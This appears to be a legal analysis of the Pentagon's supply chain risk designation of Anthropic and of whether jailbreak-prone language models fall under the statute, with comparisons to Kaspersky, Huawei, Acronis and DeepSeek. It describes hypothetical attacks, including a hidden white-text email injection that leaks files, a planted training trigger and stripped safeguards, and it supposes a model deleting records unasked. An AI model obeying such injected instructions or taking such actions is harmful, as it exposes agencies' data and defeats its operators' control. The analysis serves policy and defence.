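She also objected that the broad reading makes it unnecessary to predict a contractor's future behavior. If openly limiting a product counts as manipulating it, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce its limits presents "not only a risk but a certainty", because the contract and the product already show that the definition applies. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a ...".

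The dissent relied partly on legislative history (the committee reports, hearings and speeches from when Congress passed the law), from which Henderson concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. He concedes that legislative history is not decisive. Some observers have predicted that courts will stop using it, but he notes that Supreme Court justices with different approaches to interpretation have recently been willing to look beyond a law's text.

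The history of the older statute both supports and limits this argument. In a 2010 report on the bill that became section 3252, a Senate committee worried that the globalization of the technology industry had exposed the department to attack. It described systems that someone could exploit through "counterfeit or malicious code and other defects introduced by suppliers". This concern is plainly about enemies and tampering, which are very different from an American company arguing over contract terms. Congress later adapted section 3252's wording for FASCSA, so a court could reasonably assume that Congress still had tampering in mind.

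But a report shows which dangers prompted a law, and Congress often writes laws that cover more than those dangers. Legislative history from 2010 also cannot explain why Congress replaced "an adversary" with "any person" in 2018. The committee's phrase only partly supports the vendor, because "other defects" could include honest mistakes that an attacker later exploits. Legislative history helps Anthropic most if a judge already thinks that "manipulate" is ambiguous, because a judge who thinks that the dictionary settles the meaning has little reason to consult that history.

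### Testing the two readings of "manipulate"

Suppose a company sells small drones that are programmed not to take off near airports, and says so on the box. An Army unit then needs to launch one from a captured airfield, and the drone won't take off. The definition applies on the broad reading, because the company designed the drone to prevent a use, but not on the narrow reading, because the company deceived nobody. Both readings would cover the company if it had secretly added the airfield to the drone's list of forbidden places to hinder the Army.

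Many people will think the broad reading gives the wrong result in the first version of this case. Its supporters can reply that the definition is only one of several conditions. The agency head must also rule out less intrusive measures, and some would usually be available for a drone that avoids airports. This reply is fair if judges examine those findings closely. If they mostly defer to the agency, the definition has to do more to limit exclusions.

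The broad reading has a harder problem with the text, because section 4713 uses "manipulate" for both the act and its effect. If the word means only "skillfully operate or control", then a clerk who updates a spreadsheet column meets the definition, since the clerk is operating a product so as to control its use. Congress cannot have meant that. The definition needs a further limit, and the most natural one is that the control must be against the agency's wishes. This limit excludes the clerk without requiring the drone company to have a bad motive, so the broad reading is probably strongest with it.

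It is also the version most open to Henderson's objection, because it lets the agency decide what counts as a risk by deciding what it wants. The Defense Department used Claude Gov for about a year with the two bans in place. During that time it gave Anthropic a security clearance, and it identified no supply chain risk before March 2, 2026. By then the department no longer accepted the bans, although they had not changed.

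The narrow reading, under which "manipulate" covers only subversive acts, comes close to restoring "subvert", the word in the older definition that Congress replaced. It also may not cover threats made openly. For example, the owner of a mapping service might announce that, as a matter of conscience, it will switch the service off for any army that enters a certain country. The owner deceives no one, and it would be a stretch to call a publicly announced policy sabotage, but soldiers could still lose their maps during an operation. Officials responsible for those soldiers would say they need to be able to exclude such a supplier.

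The government's argument is strongest in cases like this one. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit. A commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and a refusal is equally disruptive whether the reasons for it are good or bad, so on this view motive matters for assigning blame but not for planning the operation.

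A vendor would answer that this is a reason not to buy the product. The department knew about Anthropic's limits and could have chosen a supplier without them, as Hegseth pointed out to Amodei. This answer is weaker for subcontractors, because a main contractor may have built the mapping service into a larger system without the department knowing. But the department can write requirements about that into its contracts without first labeling the supplier a security risk.

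A court could adopt a compromise between the two readings, though no judge in the case is known to have done so. It could hold that "manipulate" means interfering with a product in a way that the agency has not agreed to, whatever the motive. The definition would then cover a secret limit, or one that the company added later without telling anyone, but not the airport limit printed on the drone's box, which the Army knew about when it bought the drone. It would also cover the mapping company's shutdown, unless the contract allowed it. This reading explains both why Congress dropped "adversary" and why "manipulate" appears alongside words like "sabotage". Under it, the Anthropic case would have depended on whether the department had good evidence that the company would change a future version of Claude without disclosing the change. Lin found no basis for expecting covert sabotage. The D.C.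 Circuit majority did not have to consider the question, because the disclosed restrictions were enough under the broad reading.

### What stands, and the appeals

The government took four separate actions, which covered different things, and only the last of them is known to be in force.

| Action | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post of February 27 | Use of Anthropic's technology by every federal agency | Judge Lin blocked it |
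| Hegseth's post of February 27 | All business between Anthropic and companies that work with the military | Judge Lin blocked it, and the government conceded that no statute authorized it |
| Section 3252 designation | Defense purchases for national security systems | Judge Lin set it aside |
| Section 4713 designation | Defense purchases of covered articles, including through subcontractors | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

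Anthropic therefore cannot sell Claude to the Defense Department, and contractors cannot use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still buy it, and contractors can still use it elsewhere. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explained these effects in April, when courts had temporarily produced the same combination. Anthropic's victory under section 3252 probably makes little difference to its defense sales, because the section 4713 designation also covers purchases for national security systems. Its victories over the two posts matter more commercially, because the posts threatened its business with civilian agencies and with every company with a military contract.

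On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority's interpretation "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The words "and others" matter because the heads of civilian agencies have the same power under section 4713. Anthropic also argued that the decision conflicts with Lin's. This is one of its weaker arguments, because the majority accepted her result under the other statute and an appeals court does not have to follow a trial court.

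The request for a rehearing was apparently still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and appeals courts rarely grant such rehearings, though they sometimes do when a divided decision concerns an important statute.

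In the other case, the government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-2011), according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Such an appeal usually becomes moot once the trial judge issues a final decision. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment.

The D.C. Circuit case matters more for other AI developers. Only that court hears direct challenges to section 4713 exclusions, so another appeals court is unlikely to interpret the statute differently in such a case. The broad reading will govern every agency's use of section 4713 unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

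## Whether a model that can be jailbroken meets the definition

No court has ruled on whether jailbreak susceptibility is a supply chain risk, so any answer is an inference from the statutory text and from two rulings about a different problem. An agency that wanted to exclude a model on this ground would probably use section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit reads broadly. It would have to establish five things:

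1. The attacker is "any person".
2. By crafting an input, the attacker manipulates the "operation" of a covered article.
3. The effect is to disrupt or manipulate the model's function, or the information passing through it.
4. The risk belongs to the supply chain, and not merely to the way the agency uses the model.
5. Excluding the developer reduces the risk.

A developer has to defeat only one of these five points. The points about the attacker, the input and the effect come from the wording of the definition, and the point about the supply chain comes from the name Congress gave the risk. The last point comes from a separate requirement, which the D.C. Circuit quotes, that the agency head find that using the power "is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk".

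### The attacker

The phrase "any person" plainly includes a foreign spy, a fraudster and a bored employee. A developer's best objection is that the phrase is broader than the law around it. Section 4713 allows actions only against a source, so Congress was presumably thinking of people who tamper with a product on its way to the agency. The Anthropic case is consistent with that reading. Judge Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Because the feared manipulator was the supplier itself, the court did not need to decide whether a stranger would also count.

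The government can reply that Congress used "source" throughout section 4713 but chose "person" for the definition. Limiting the definition to suppliers would not suit the older statute, section 3252, either. That statute is about adversaries such as a spy agency that intercepts a crate of routers and alters them, and such an agency is not a supplier. If these laws exclude jailbreaks, the word "person" is probably not the reason.

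Section 3252 requires the attacker to be an adversary, which would not cover an employee who jailbreaks a chatbot out of curiosity. In a case based on jailbreaking, the government would in one way be better placed than it was against Anthropic. Judge Lin found no "articulable basis" for suspecting that the company would commit sabotage, but any judge would readily accept that foreign intelligence services try to get into American military networks. The definition doesn't require the adversary to be the excluded source, so the department could in principle exclude an innocent developer whose product an adversary could exploit.

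### The crafted input

The D.C. Circuit majority adopted a dictionary sense of "manipulate", roughly skillful control, that fairly describes what a jailbreaker does with words. Explaining the government's concern, its lawyer Eric Hamilton told a hearing that Anthropic might interfere with Claude so that it no longer worked "in the way DoW expects", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. His description would also fit a prompt injection, in which a stranger rather than Anthropic interferes with the model.

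The definition lists "operation" separately from "design" and "integrity", so an attacker can meet it without altering the product. The developer can object that a jailbreak is misuse and not tampering, because a deployed model is the same after a malicious prompt as it was before. But the prompt still changes what the model does, just as a false satellite signal can make an unaltered navigation unit send a truck to the wrong depot.

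A second objection is that everyone who uses a language model controls it with text, even a clerk who asks for a summary. As with the clerk and the spreadsheet, the answer is to count only control that goes against the agency's wishes.

Judge Henderson's narrow reading protects a company that openly restricts its model, but it does much less for a company whose model is easy to hijack. A prompt injection usually hides instructions where the human reader will not notice them, which is a clear case of an "intentionally subversive" act "carried out through deceptive means". At the hearing Henderson said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic, as Bloomberg Government reported, but she would readily see it in an email written to steal files. Lin described section 3252 as directed at "covert acts or hacks", and a hostile service's prompt injection is both.

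Jailbreaks by authorized users fit the narrow reading less well. These users often lie to the model, for example by claiming to be a nurse. But Henderson was contrasting deception with a contractor's honesty toward the government, so she may not have meant lying to software. It probably matters more whether the user hid the attempt from the agency. A tester whom the agency hired to try jailbreaks isn't deceiving the agency.

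### The effect

A jailbreak usually satisfies this element easily. If a jailbroken model forwards personnel files to a stranger, someone has used it to "surveil" and has manipulated information passing through it. If it leaves a warning out of a summary, someone has manipulated its function.

The developer's best objection is that a fraudster who jailbreaks a subscription chatbot to write scam letters has not affected any agency system. The Defense Department's rules, which the Northern District of California quotes, define information technology as equipment that the agency uses itself, or that a contractor uses under a contract requiring it. The definition excludes equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally, and the fraudster's subscription has even less connection to an agency. Section 4713 probably has a similar limit, because it concerns agencies' own purchases. A jailbreak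 of the public product is therefore only evidence of what might happen to the agency's copy.

Another objection is that the definition has no minimum level of harm. On the broad reading, someone who gets a tax-form assistant to write a limerick has manipulated its function. The narrow reading would exclude that case because nobody would call it subversion. Under section 3252, the government would also have to show that the attacker might "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system. It could argue that a safeguard is part of the system's function, so defeating it degrades the system. That argument is good if the safeguard protects secrets, but weak if it only keeps the assistant on topic.

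### Supply chain or ordinary use

The argument so far is far too broad, because if any exploitable flaw is enough, all software qualifies, as with the unpatched document viewer. The problem is worse for language models because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, whereas the viewer's developer can release a patch that removes the flaw. If being susceptible to prompt injection is enough, every language model is a supply chain risk from release until retirement.

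The developer can also cite *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply a chemical weapons law to a woman who had put irritant chemicals on another woman's doorknob and mailbox. The statutory definition literally covered what she did, but the Court also considered what people ordinarily mean by "chemical weapon". A judge could likewise ask what people ordinarily mean by "supply chain risk", and most people would not mention an email that arrived long after delivery. The precedent fits imperfectly because the Court was mainly protecting the states' authority over local crime, which federal purchasing does not threaten.

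If there is a limit, it should probably depend on how the manipulation reaches the model. Manipulation would be a supply chain risk if it comes through something suppliers provide, such as the training data, the model file, a new version or the hosting service. It would be an ordinary operating risk if it comes through something the agency feeds in, such as an email or an employee's prompt. Under this limit, "any person" would keep its full breadth, because a stranger can corrupt training data or break into a hosting company. "Operation" would also still have a meaning, because suppliers operate the models they host. Most jailbreaks and prompt injections would not count as supply chain risks.

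The government would answer that the text contains no such limit, and that the D.C. Circuit majority refused to add a requirement of bad motive that the text also lacks. According to CCIA, the majority also found that the Act does not require surreptitious intent. The majority opinion describes the Act as a way to keep agencies from using "information technologies that pose a risk to national security", which emphasizes the technology rather than the route of an attack.

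The government can also argue, more practically, that an agency can change a weak password or reconfigure a firewall but usually cannot retrain a commercial model. How readily a model follows instructions in a stranger's text depends largely on training the developer did before delivery. The agency therefore acquires the weakness from its supplier along with the product, and choosing a different supplier is one of the few ways to avoid it. This is the best argument for treating jailbreak susceptibility as a supply chain matter. But an agency also acquires a badly written browser's flaws from its supplier, so the argument does not explain why the definition would not cover all software.

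The government could solve that problem by applying the definition only to models that are markedly easier to subvert than their competitors. This would be a sensible policy, and the interagency council's list of relevant information includes the alternatives on the market. But the definition itself does not depend on how a product compares with others.

A limit based on the route of the attack seems to fit the purpose of a supply chain law better. A judge who favored the narrow reading or was applying section 3252 would probably adopt a similar limit. The developer's chances are lower in the D.C. Circuit while the September decision stands, because the majority was willing to accept a broad result. But the decision does not rule the limit out, because Anthropic shapes Claude through training, so the manipulation in that case came from the supplier on any view.

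### Whether the required findings are limit enough

Government lawyers could concede that every language model meets the definition but argue that this does no harm, because officials must make three further findings before an ordinary exclusion. They must find that the risk is significant, that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. An agency that uses a model only to draft press releases could hardly make all three findings honestly.

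How much protection this gives depends on how closely judges look. Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit as accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every possible use of Claude. An agency worried about prompt injection could similarly claim that it has no time to study which permissions and filters would make each use safe. Lin read nearly identical wording in section 3252 more strictly. She italicized "necessary" and held that officials would "effectively gut" the requirement if they could apply the label to any supplier they found arrogant or hard to trust.

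If every developer meets the definition, even strictly reviewed findings would do little to restrict which developer an official may act against, although they would restrict when the official may act. An official who already disliked one company could choose it first and then collect evidence of jailbreaks, which would exist for any model. The findings would be an adequate limit only if courts required officials to explain why that developer's product was worse than its likely replacement.

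### Whether exclusion reduces the risk

That comparison is also hard to avoid under the last premise. Excluding Anthropic would remove the risk that the D.C. Circuit identified if the replacement vendor did not impose Anthropic's restrictions, and Hegseth had told the company that other vendors never raised its concerns. Excluding a model because it can be jailbroken would not remove that risk, since the replacement will also be susceptible to some degree. If the government repeated its concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, a jailbreak case would very likely fail.

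The government replies that "reducing" a risk does not mean eliminating it. Attack success rates differ between models, so switching models can reduce the risk. An agency could also remove the excluded model without replacing it. That would reduce the risk too, but it would reflect a judgment about language models in general, which is a poor reason to exclude one company.

Exclusion is also a poor remedy for jailbreaking. How susceptible a model is depends on its version and setup, but section 4713 acts against the company, so the exclusion still covers a much more resistant version released a month later. An exclusion may also do too little. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Justice Department's position on general licenses left contractors free to write national security software with Claude, unless the Defense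 Department forbade it under some other authority. An attacker who hijacked a coding assistant could insert a flaw into that software, so an exclusion on those terms might miss one of the most serious dangers.

### Six cases

The table gives the likely result for six situations. All the results are inferences, and the last column assumes the model is part of a national security system.

| Case | Section 4713, broad reading | Section 4713, narrow reading | Section 3252 |
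|---|---|---|---|
| An emailed prompt injection makes an agency's assistant leak files | Probably covered | Doubtful | Probably not covered, though a foreign service's email comes close |
| An employee jailbreaks the agency's own chatbot | Within the words, but probably not a supply chain risk | Not covered | Not covered |
| A supplier plants a trigger in training | Covered | Covered | Covered if the supplier is hostile |
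| A developer knows of a flaw and will not fix it | Probably covered, because of what attackers may do | Doubtful | Probably not covered |
| A third party strips the safeguards from an open-weight model | Covered if the altered copy reaches the agency | Covered if the third party also disguises the change | Covered if the third party is also an adversary |
| A model misbehaves with no person behind it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

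A benefits office might use an AI assistant to read incoming mail, search case files and send replies. A stranger sends an email with instructions in white text on a white background to attach the twenty most recent files to the reply, and the assistant does so. The attacker, the input and the effect all satisfy section 4713 on either reading, so the result depends on whether the supply chain premise holds. The agency should also consider which supplier to blame, since the main contractor is a source too. If the contractor connected the assistant to the case files and let it send mail without anyone's approval, those choices did at least as much damage as the developer's training.

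A clerk who persuades the agency's chatbot to reveal a colleague's salary is an easier case for the developer. The clerk, the prompt and the access all come from inside the agency, so a judge could rule the case out by reading only a modest supply chain limit into the definition. Excluding the developer would also help little, since the clerk could try the same thing on the next chatbot. If the chatbot can retrieve salaries that the clerk may not see, the agency has set its permissions incorrectly. The agency may even approve of some jailbreaks, such as when staff get around a developer's refusal to do lawful work, and it could not sensibly call conduct it authorized a manipulation of the product.

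A planted trigger is the case Congress most obviously had in mind. Suppose a supplier trains a document-screening model to approve any shipping document that contains a certain company's name. That is maliciously introducing an unwanted function, so nobody has to decide what "manipulate" means. The difficulty is finding evidence. By the end of the California case, the government was describing the threat from Anthropic as "model poisoning", but Lin found no support for this in the record. The definition would also cover an outsider who posts corrupted text online in the hope that developers will train on it. A developer that is careless about its training data therefore creates something close to a supply chain risk, even if its finished model is hard to jailbreak.

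Suppose a developer learns that a certain string of characters makes its model ignore the operator's instructions, but decides that retraining would cost too much. The D.C. Circuit majority asked what the company does, and the verbs in the definition all describe acts, but this developer does nothing. Treating its decision as a manipulation of "maintenance" would turn every announcement that a product is going out of support into a supply chain risk. The risk has to come from outsiders who might use the string, as with the emailed injection. The government has better evidence here, because the method is known and no fix is coming, which makes it easier to argue that milder steps will not work. If the developer hides the flaw from the agency to keep it as a customer, that looks more like fraud than subversion. Section 3252 would clearly apply only if the developer was leaving the flaw open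 for an adversary.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. If a third party removes the safeguards and runs the result on a private computer, no agency product is affected. If the altered copy reaches an agency, someone has manipulated the product's design and integrity before delivery, as a counterfeiter might. Under the narrow reading, it matters whether the third party passed the copy off as the original or labeled it as altered. Either way, the natural source to exclude is the third party, or a reseller that failed to check the file. Excluding the original developer would do little, because a contractor can download a public copy of the model without buying anything from the developer. The agency can instead require contractors to get the file from the developer and confirm that it matches the published version. The government could argue that a developer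 who publishes a model knows that others will remove its safeguards. That is true, but other people create that risk, and the agency can check for it.

Finally, an agency might tell a model to free up storage space, and the model might delete a year of inspection records even though nobody attacked it or wanted the records deleted. The Northern District of California noted that language models can act in ways their trainers did not intend, and that this is more dangerous when they work with little supervision. The risk is real, but the definition requires a person, and software is not a "person" under the general federal definition of the word. The government might argue that the developer manipulated the model's design by training it, and that the lost records were the result. This argument works only if "so as to" describes results as well as purposes, and it would make every programming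 mistake a supply chain risk. Part of what the Defense Department's memorandum called "drift" is also unintended behavior of this kind, since a new version may simply turn out worse than the old one. An agency worried about such failures can refuse to buy the model, and should not need an exclusion authority to do so.

### Why both strong and weak safeguards may qualify

Together, the D.C. Circuit's holding and the argument about jailbreaks make it hard to see how a developer could keep its model outside the definition. A developer that trains its model to refuse certain requests designs the product to "deny" a function, which is how the majority treated Anthropic. If the model gives way easily instead, outsiders can "manipulate" its operation.

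One test is whether a developer could design a model that falls outside the definition. If the developer removes all its restrictions and lets the agency write the rules, it no longer denies the agency anything. But a stranger can still hide instructions in a document, and a model trained to comply with nearly everything may comply with those too. If the developer instead trains the model to ignore any instruction inside a document, the model will sometimes ignore a genuine one, such as an order that a commander has forwarded as an attachment. The agency then loses a function because of a design choice. If manipulation has to be against the agency's wishes, the agency could hardly complain about a precaution it had requested. But the model would still be somewhat susceptible to prompt injection, as every current language model seems to be.

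The part of this dilemma about weak safeguards is less well established than the part about refusals, which rests on a holding. No court has accepted the inference about weak safeguards, and it fails if the risk has to reach the model through the supply chain.

The government's best response is to accept the result and deny that it is absurd. It can argue that the definition identifies a kind of danger every product has to some degree, and that officials decide how much is too much. Similarly, every building can burn, but a fire inspector closes only the dangerous ones. The statutory phrase "reducing supply chain risk" supports this reading, because only something that exists in degrees can be reduced. The interagency council's scores for threat and vulnerability also support it.

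Section 4713 sets no standard for models comparable to a fire code's rule on how many exits a building needs. According to a summary of the case, the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and treated balancing a new technology's risks as his responsibility. If every model meets the definition and judges largely leave that balancing to officials, an agency could exclude a strict developer for its refusals or a lenient one because its model can be jailbroken, and little in the definition would prevent either.

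A court would need to make two separate changes to protect both strict and lenient developers. Adopting Henderson's narrow reading would protect a developer that restricts its model openly, but not a lenient one, because a prompt injection is deceptive. Limiting the statute to manipulation that comes through the supply chain would protect the lenient developer but not the strict one, because a developer's own training is part of the supply chain. The D.C. Circuit could adopt the supply chain limit in a future case without overruling its Anthropic decision, but only the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress could adopt the narrow reading.

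## Earlier exclusions and bans, and what they rested on

Congress and federal agencies have excluded several technology suppliers since 2017, and their reasons help show what officials have understood supply chain risk to mean. Some reasons concern control, where a hostile government owns the supplier or can give it orders. Others concern exploitability, where the product would give an attacker a good way into an agency's systems, whoever made it. For an agency to exclude a model solely because people can jailbreak it, exploitability would have to be sufficient grounds by itself.

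### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab, a cybersecurity company based in Moscow, described itself as one of the world's four leading security vendors. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Marco Rubio asked six heads of intelligence agencies whether they would install its software on their own computers, and all six said no. That September, Elaine Duke, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, issued a cybersecurity directive against the company. Civilian agencies had to find Kaspersky products on their systems within 30 days, plan their removal within 60 days, and start removing them after 90 days.

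Jeanette Manfra, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, gave Congress three reasons, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence. Russian law let the intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept communications that crossed Russian networks. Any antivirus software also has broad access to the computers it protects, which an attacker could exploit.

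The department came close to treating this access as a danger in its own right. In a sentence that did not mention Russia, it warned that "malicious cyber actors" could exploit the software's privileges, according to Data Center Knowledge's *US Bans All Kaspersky Lab Products From Federal Agencies*. But access cannot explain why Duke singled out Kaspersky, because its competitors' products had the same access. She asked agencies to list the products they would use instead, and a replacement antivirus program would need similar privileges.

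Control doesn't fully explain the directive either. Duke exempted two Kaspersky services, one that supplied information about threats and one that trained staff, although the same company provided them under the same Russian laws. This was probably because a training course doesn't run on an agency's computers with special privileges. That explanation is imperfect, since she also left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which does run there, though perhaps that code was too hard to find in 30 days. The directive makes most sense as a response to the combination of software with deep access and a supplier that Russia could compel or spy on.

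The directive also had a different legal basis from a supply chain exclusion. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) cites a statute that allows directives against any known or reasonably suspected "information security threat, vulnerability, or risk". Neither definition of supply chain risk mentions vulnerability. So even if Duke had acted only because the software was exploitable, her directive would not show that an agency can do the same under section 4713.

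Kaspersky Lab (2017) replied that it had no "inappropriate ties with any government". In its lawsuit, Kaspersky Lab (2018) added that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach of government systems.

In December 2017, Congress went further than Duke. Section 1634 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2018 barred every part of the federal government from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky "developed or provided, in whole or in part". The ban covered national security systems, which Duke's directive did not, and had no exception for training or code inside other products. Congress therefore gave more weight to control. Once it had decided not to trust the company, it did not consider how much access each product had.

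Kaspersky argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in November 2018. The court mainly asked whether the burden on Kaspersky was so far out of proportion to the law's stated purpose that Congress must have meant to punish the company. Judge David Tatel concluded that Congress had a real security purpose and had chosen a reasonable way to pursue it.

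Much of Tatel's reasoning would help the government in a case about jailbreaks. He accepted expert testimony that Russia could use the software as a way into federal computers "with or without Kaspersky's willing cooperation". One witness had explained that Russia's surveillance laws might let the company provide access passively, without taking part in any operation. Tatel compared an attacker who exploits antivirus software to a thief with a security guard's stolen master key. The guard in that comparison may have done nothing wrong. Tatel also held that Congress did not have to wait for a threat to cause "empirically provable consequences". On this reasoning, the government can stop using an innocent company's product before anyone has misused it.

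Kaspersky had proposed milder measures, such as a ban with an end date, a requirement to leave Russia, or ordinary debarment. Tatel answered that each would either protect federal computers less or do little to help the company. Debarment, for example, would not have removed software that agencies had already bought and installed.

But Tatel also relied on differences between Kaspersky and other companies. Kaspersky objected that Congress should have written a general rule for security companies with ties to Russia, since many others did business there. Tatel replied that Kaspersky had identified no other product "as vulnerable to malicious exploitation" and that its Russian ties differed in degree and kind from those of other firms, putting it "in a class of its own". He did not say whether either difference would have been enough alone.

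The court never decided whether Duke had good grounds for the directive. The judges dismissed that part of the case because Section 1634 banned everything the directive did and more, so canceling the directive would not have helped Kaspersky. The trial judge had written, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), that network security depends on "preventive action to minimize vulnerabilities". That sentence helps the government, but it comes from the opinion's opening paragraph and is not a holding about what counts as a reason to exclude a supplier.

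In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky from providing antivirus software or other cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States, not just the government, according to *Removal of Kaspersky-branded Products* from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Tatel's 2018 opinion is less help in defending a ban of that kind, because he emphasized that private customers remained free to buy from the company.

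### Huawei and ZTE

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Many small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 generally bars federal agencies from buying systems in which Huawei or ZTE telecommunications equipment is an essential component. It also bars them from contracting with a company that uses such systems, even if the company uses them only for work unrelated to the government. This makes section 889 broader than any FASCSA order. The Secretary of Defense can add other companies after consulting intelligence or FBI officials, if the secretary reasonably believes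 that the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to them. The secretary doesn't have to find anything wrong with their equipment.

Exploitability still has a role, because Congress exempted equipment that cannot route or redirect users' traffic or provide visibility into the data it handles. A Huawei part that can do both is covered even if nobody has found a flaw in it. Suppliers fall under the ban because of who controls them, but agencies must avoid only the equipment that has these capabilities.

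Huawei sued in federal court in Texas in 2019, arguing among other things that section 889 was a bill of attainder and denied it due process. Judge Amos Mazzant ruled for the government in *Huawei Technologies USA v. United States* in February 2020, drawing on the Kaspersky decision. As in that case, the outcome depended on whether Congress had a genuine protective purpose, so he did not need to find that Huawei had ever spied for China or that its equipment was unusually insecure. An AI developer challenging a section 4713 exclusion would instead be asking whether an official had met the conditions Congress set in the statute.

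### Acronis

The first published FASCSA order was against Acronis AG, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. The Director of National Intelligence published it on September 15, 2025, effective July 11, with no end date. Intelligence agencies had to stop buying Acronis products and remove them from their systems and from any system that handles sensitive compartmented information, a tightly restricted category of intelligence.

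The public listing, which appears in Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025), gives no reasons. It refers to information the government sent Acronis in a notice and directs readers to a classified network for more. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) suggests that the reasons may be classified.

The Department of Homeland Security was more open in its own order for civilian agencies, signed on July 31, 2026 and published on October 30. According to Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026), the stated risks include the privileged or "root" access (full administrative control) that Acronis's tools have to customers' systems. Agencies had 180 days to remove the products, and the department encouraged them to add logging and watch for data leaving their networks in the meantime.

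This might be the most useful precedent for an agency worried about jailbreaks, because Switzerland is not an adversary of the United States and one risk in the published explanation concerns what the product can do. If root access was enough, exploitability alone can justify a FASCSA order, which uses the same definition of supply chain risk as section 4713.

That is probably reading too much into it. Backup software generally needs deep access to the files it copies, and the department did not order agencies to stop using backup software in general, so something must have distinguished Acronis from its competitors. It could be intelligence about who has influence over the company, which would make this another case about control, or a specific weakness in the software. The second would help the government a great deal in a jailbreak case, but the published reason does not establish it.

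### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, on July 24, 2026. It appears to be the first FASCSA order to name a developer of language models. The department published it in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they have, though they can ask for exceptions. The order does not cover national security systems.

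The department said that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the department was concerned, among other things, that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could get into the company's infrastructure and obtain sensitive American data. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "overstretching" the idea of national security.

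Those two concerns are about control, and they are strongest for DeepSeek's own app, which sends what users type to the company. They are weaker when an American company runs one of DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own computers, because no data has to go to China. Yet the order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). It would seem to cover an American help-desk program that contains a DeepSeek model, wherever the program runs.

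To justify that part of the order, the government would need a reason that concerns the model itself. The most natural one is that the Chinese government could have had a hidden behavior trained into the model, which either reading of section 4713 would cover. Another is that DeepSeek's models are easy to subvert, as US government testers had found. The phrase "multiple threat vectors" is broad enough to include that weakness. But the order also rests on China's influence over the company, so it can't show that the weakness alone would have justified an order against a developer in, say, Canada.

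In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Defense Department to exclude and remove AI from DeepSeek and its backer, the Chinese investment firm High-Flyer. Congress identified the models by their developers, not by how they performed in any security test.

A bill called the No Adversarial AI Act would extend this approach to whole countries. Representative John Moolenaar, one of its sponsors, described it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) as "banning all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems". The bill had not passed when he said this in October. A rule based purely on origin would exclude a Chinese model even if it resisted every known jailbreak, and would permit an American model that resisted none. Supporters could reasonably answer that testing for jailbreaks reveals little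 about what a hostile government may have planted in a model during training.

Product security is part of their argument. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese models finds that the models' "behavior and security properties" can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. That is a reason to distrust test results when the developer may be hostile. It is less persuasive when nobody suspects the developer of hiding anything, although honest developers' models can also have undiscovered weaknesses.

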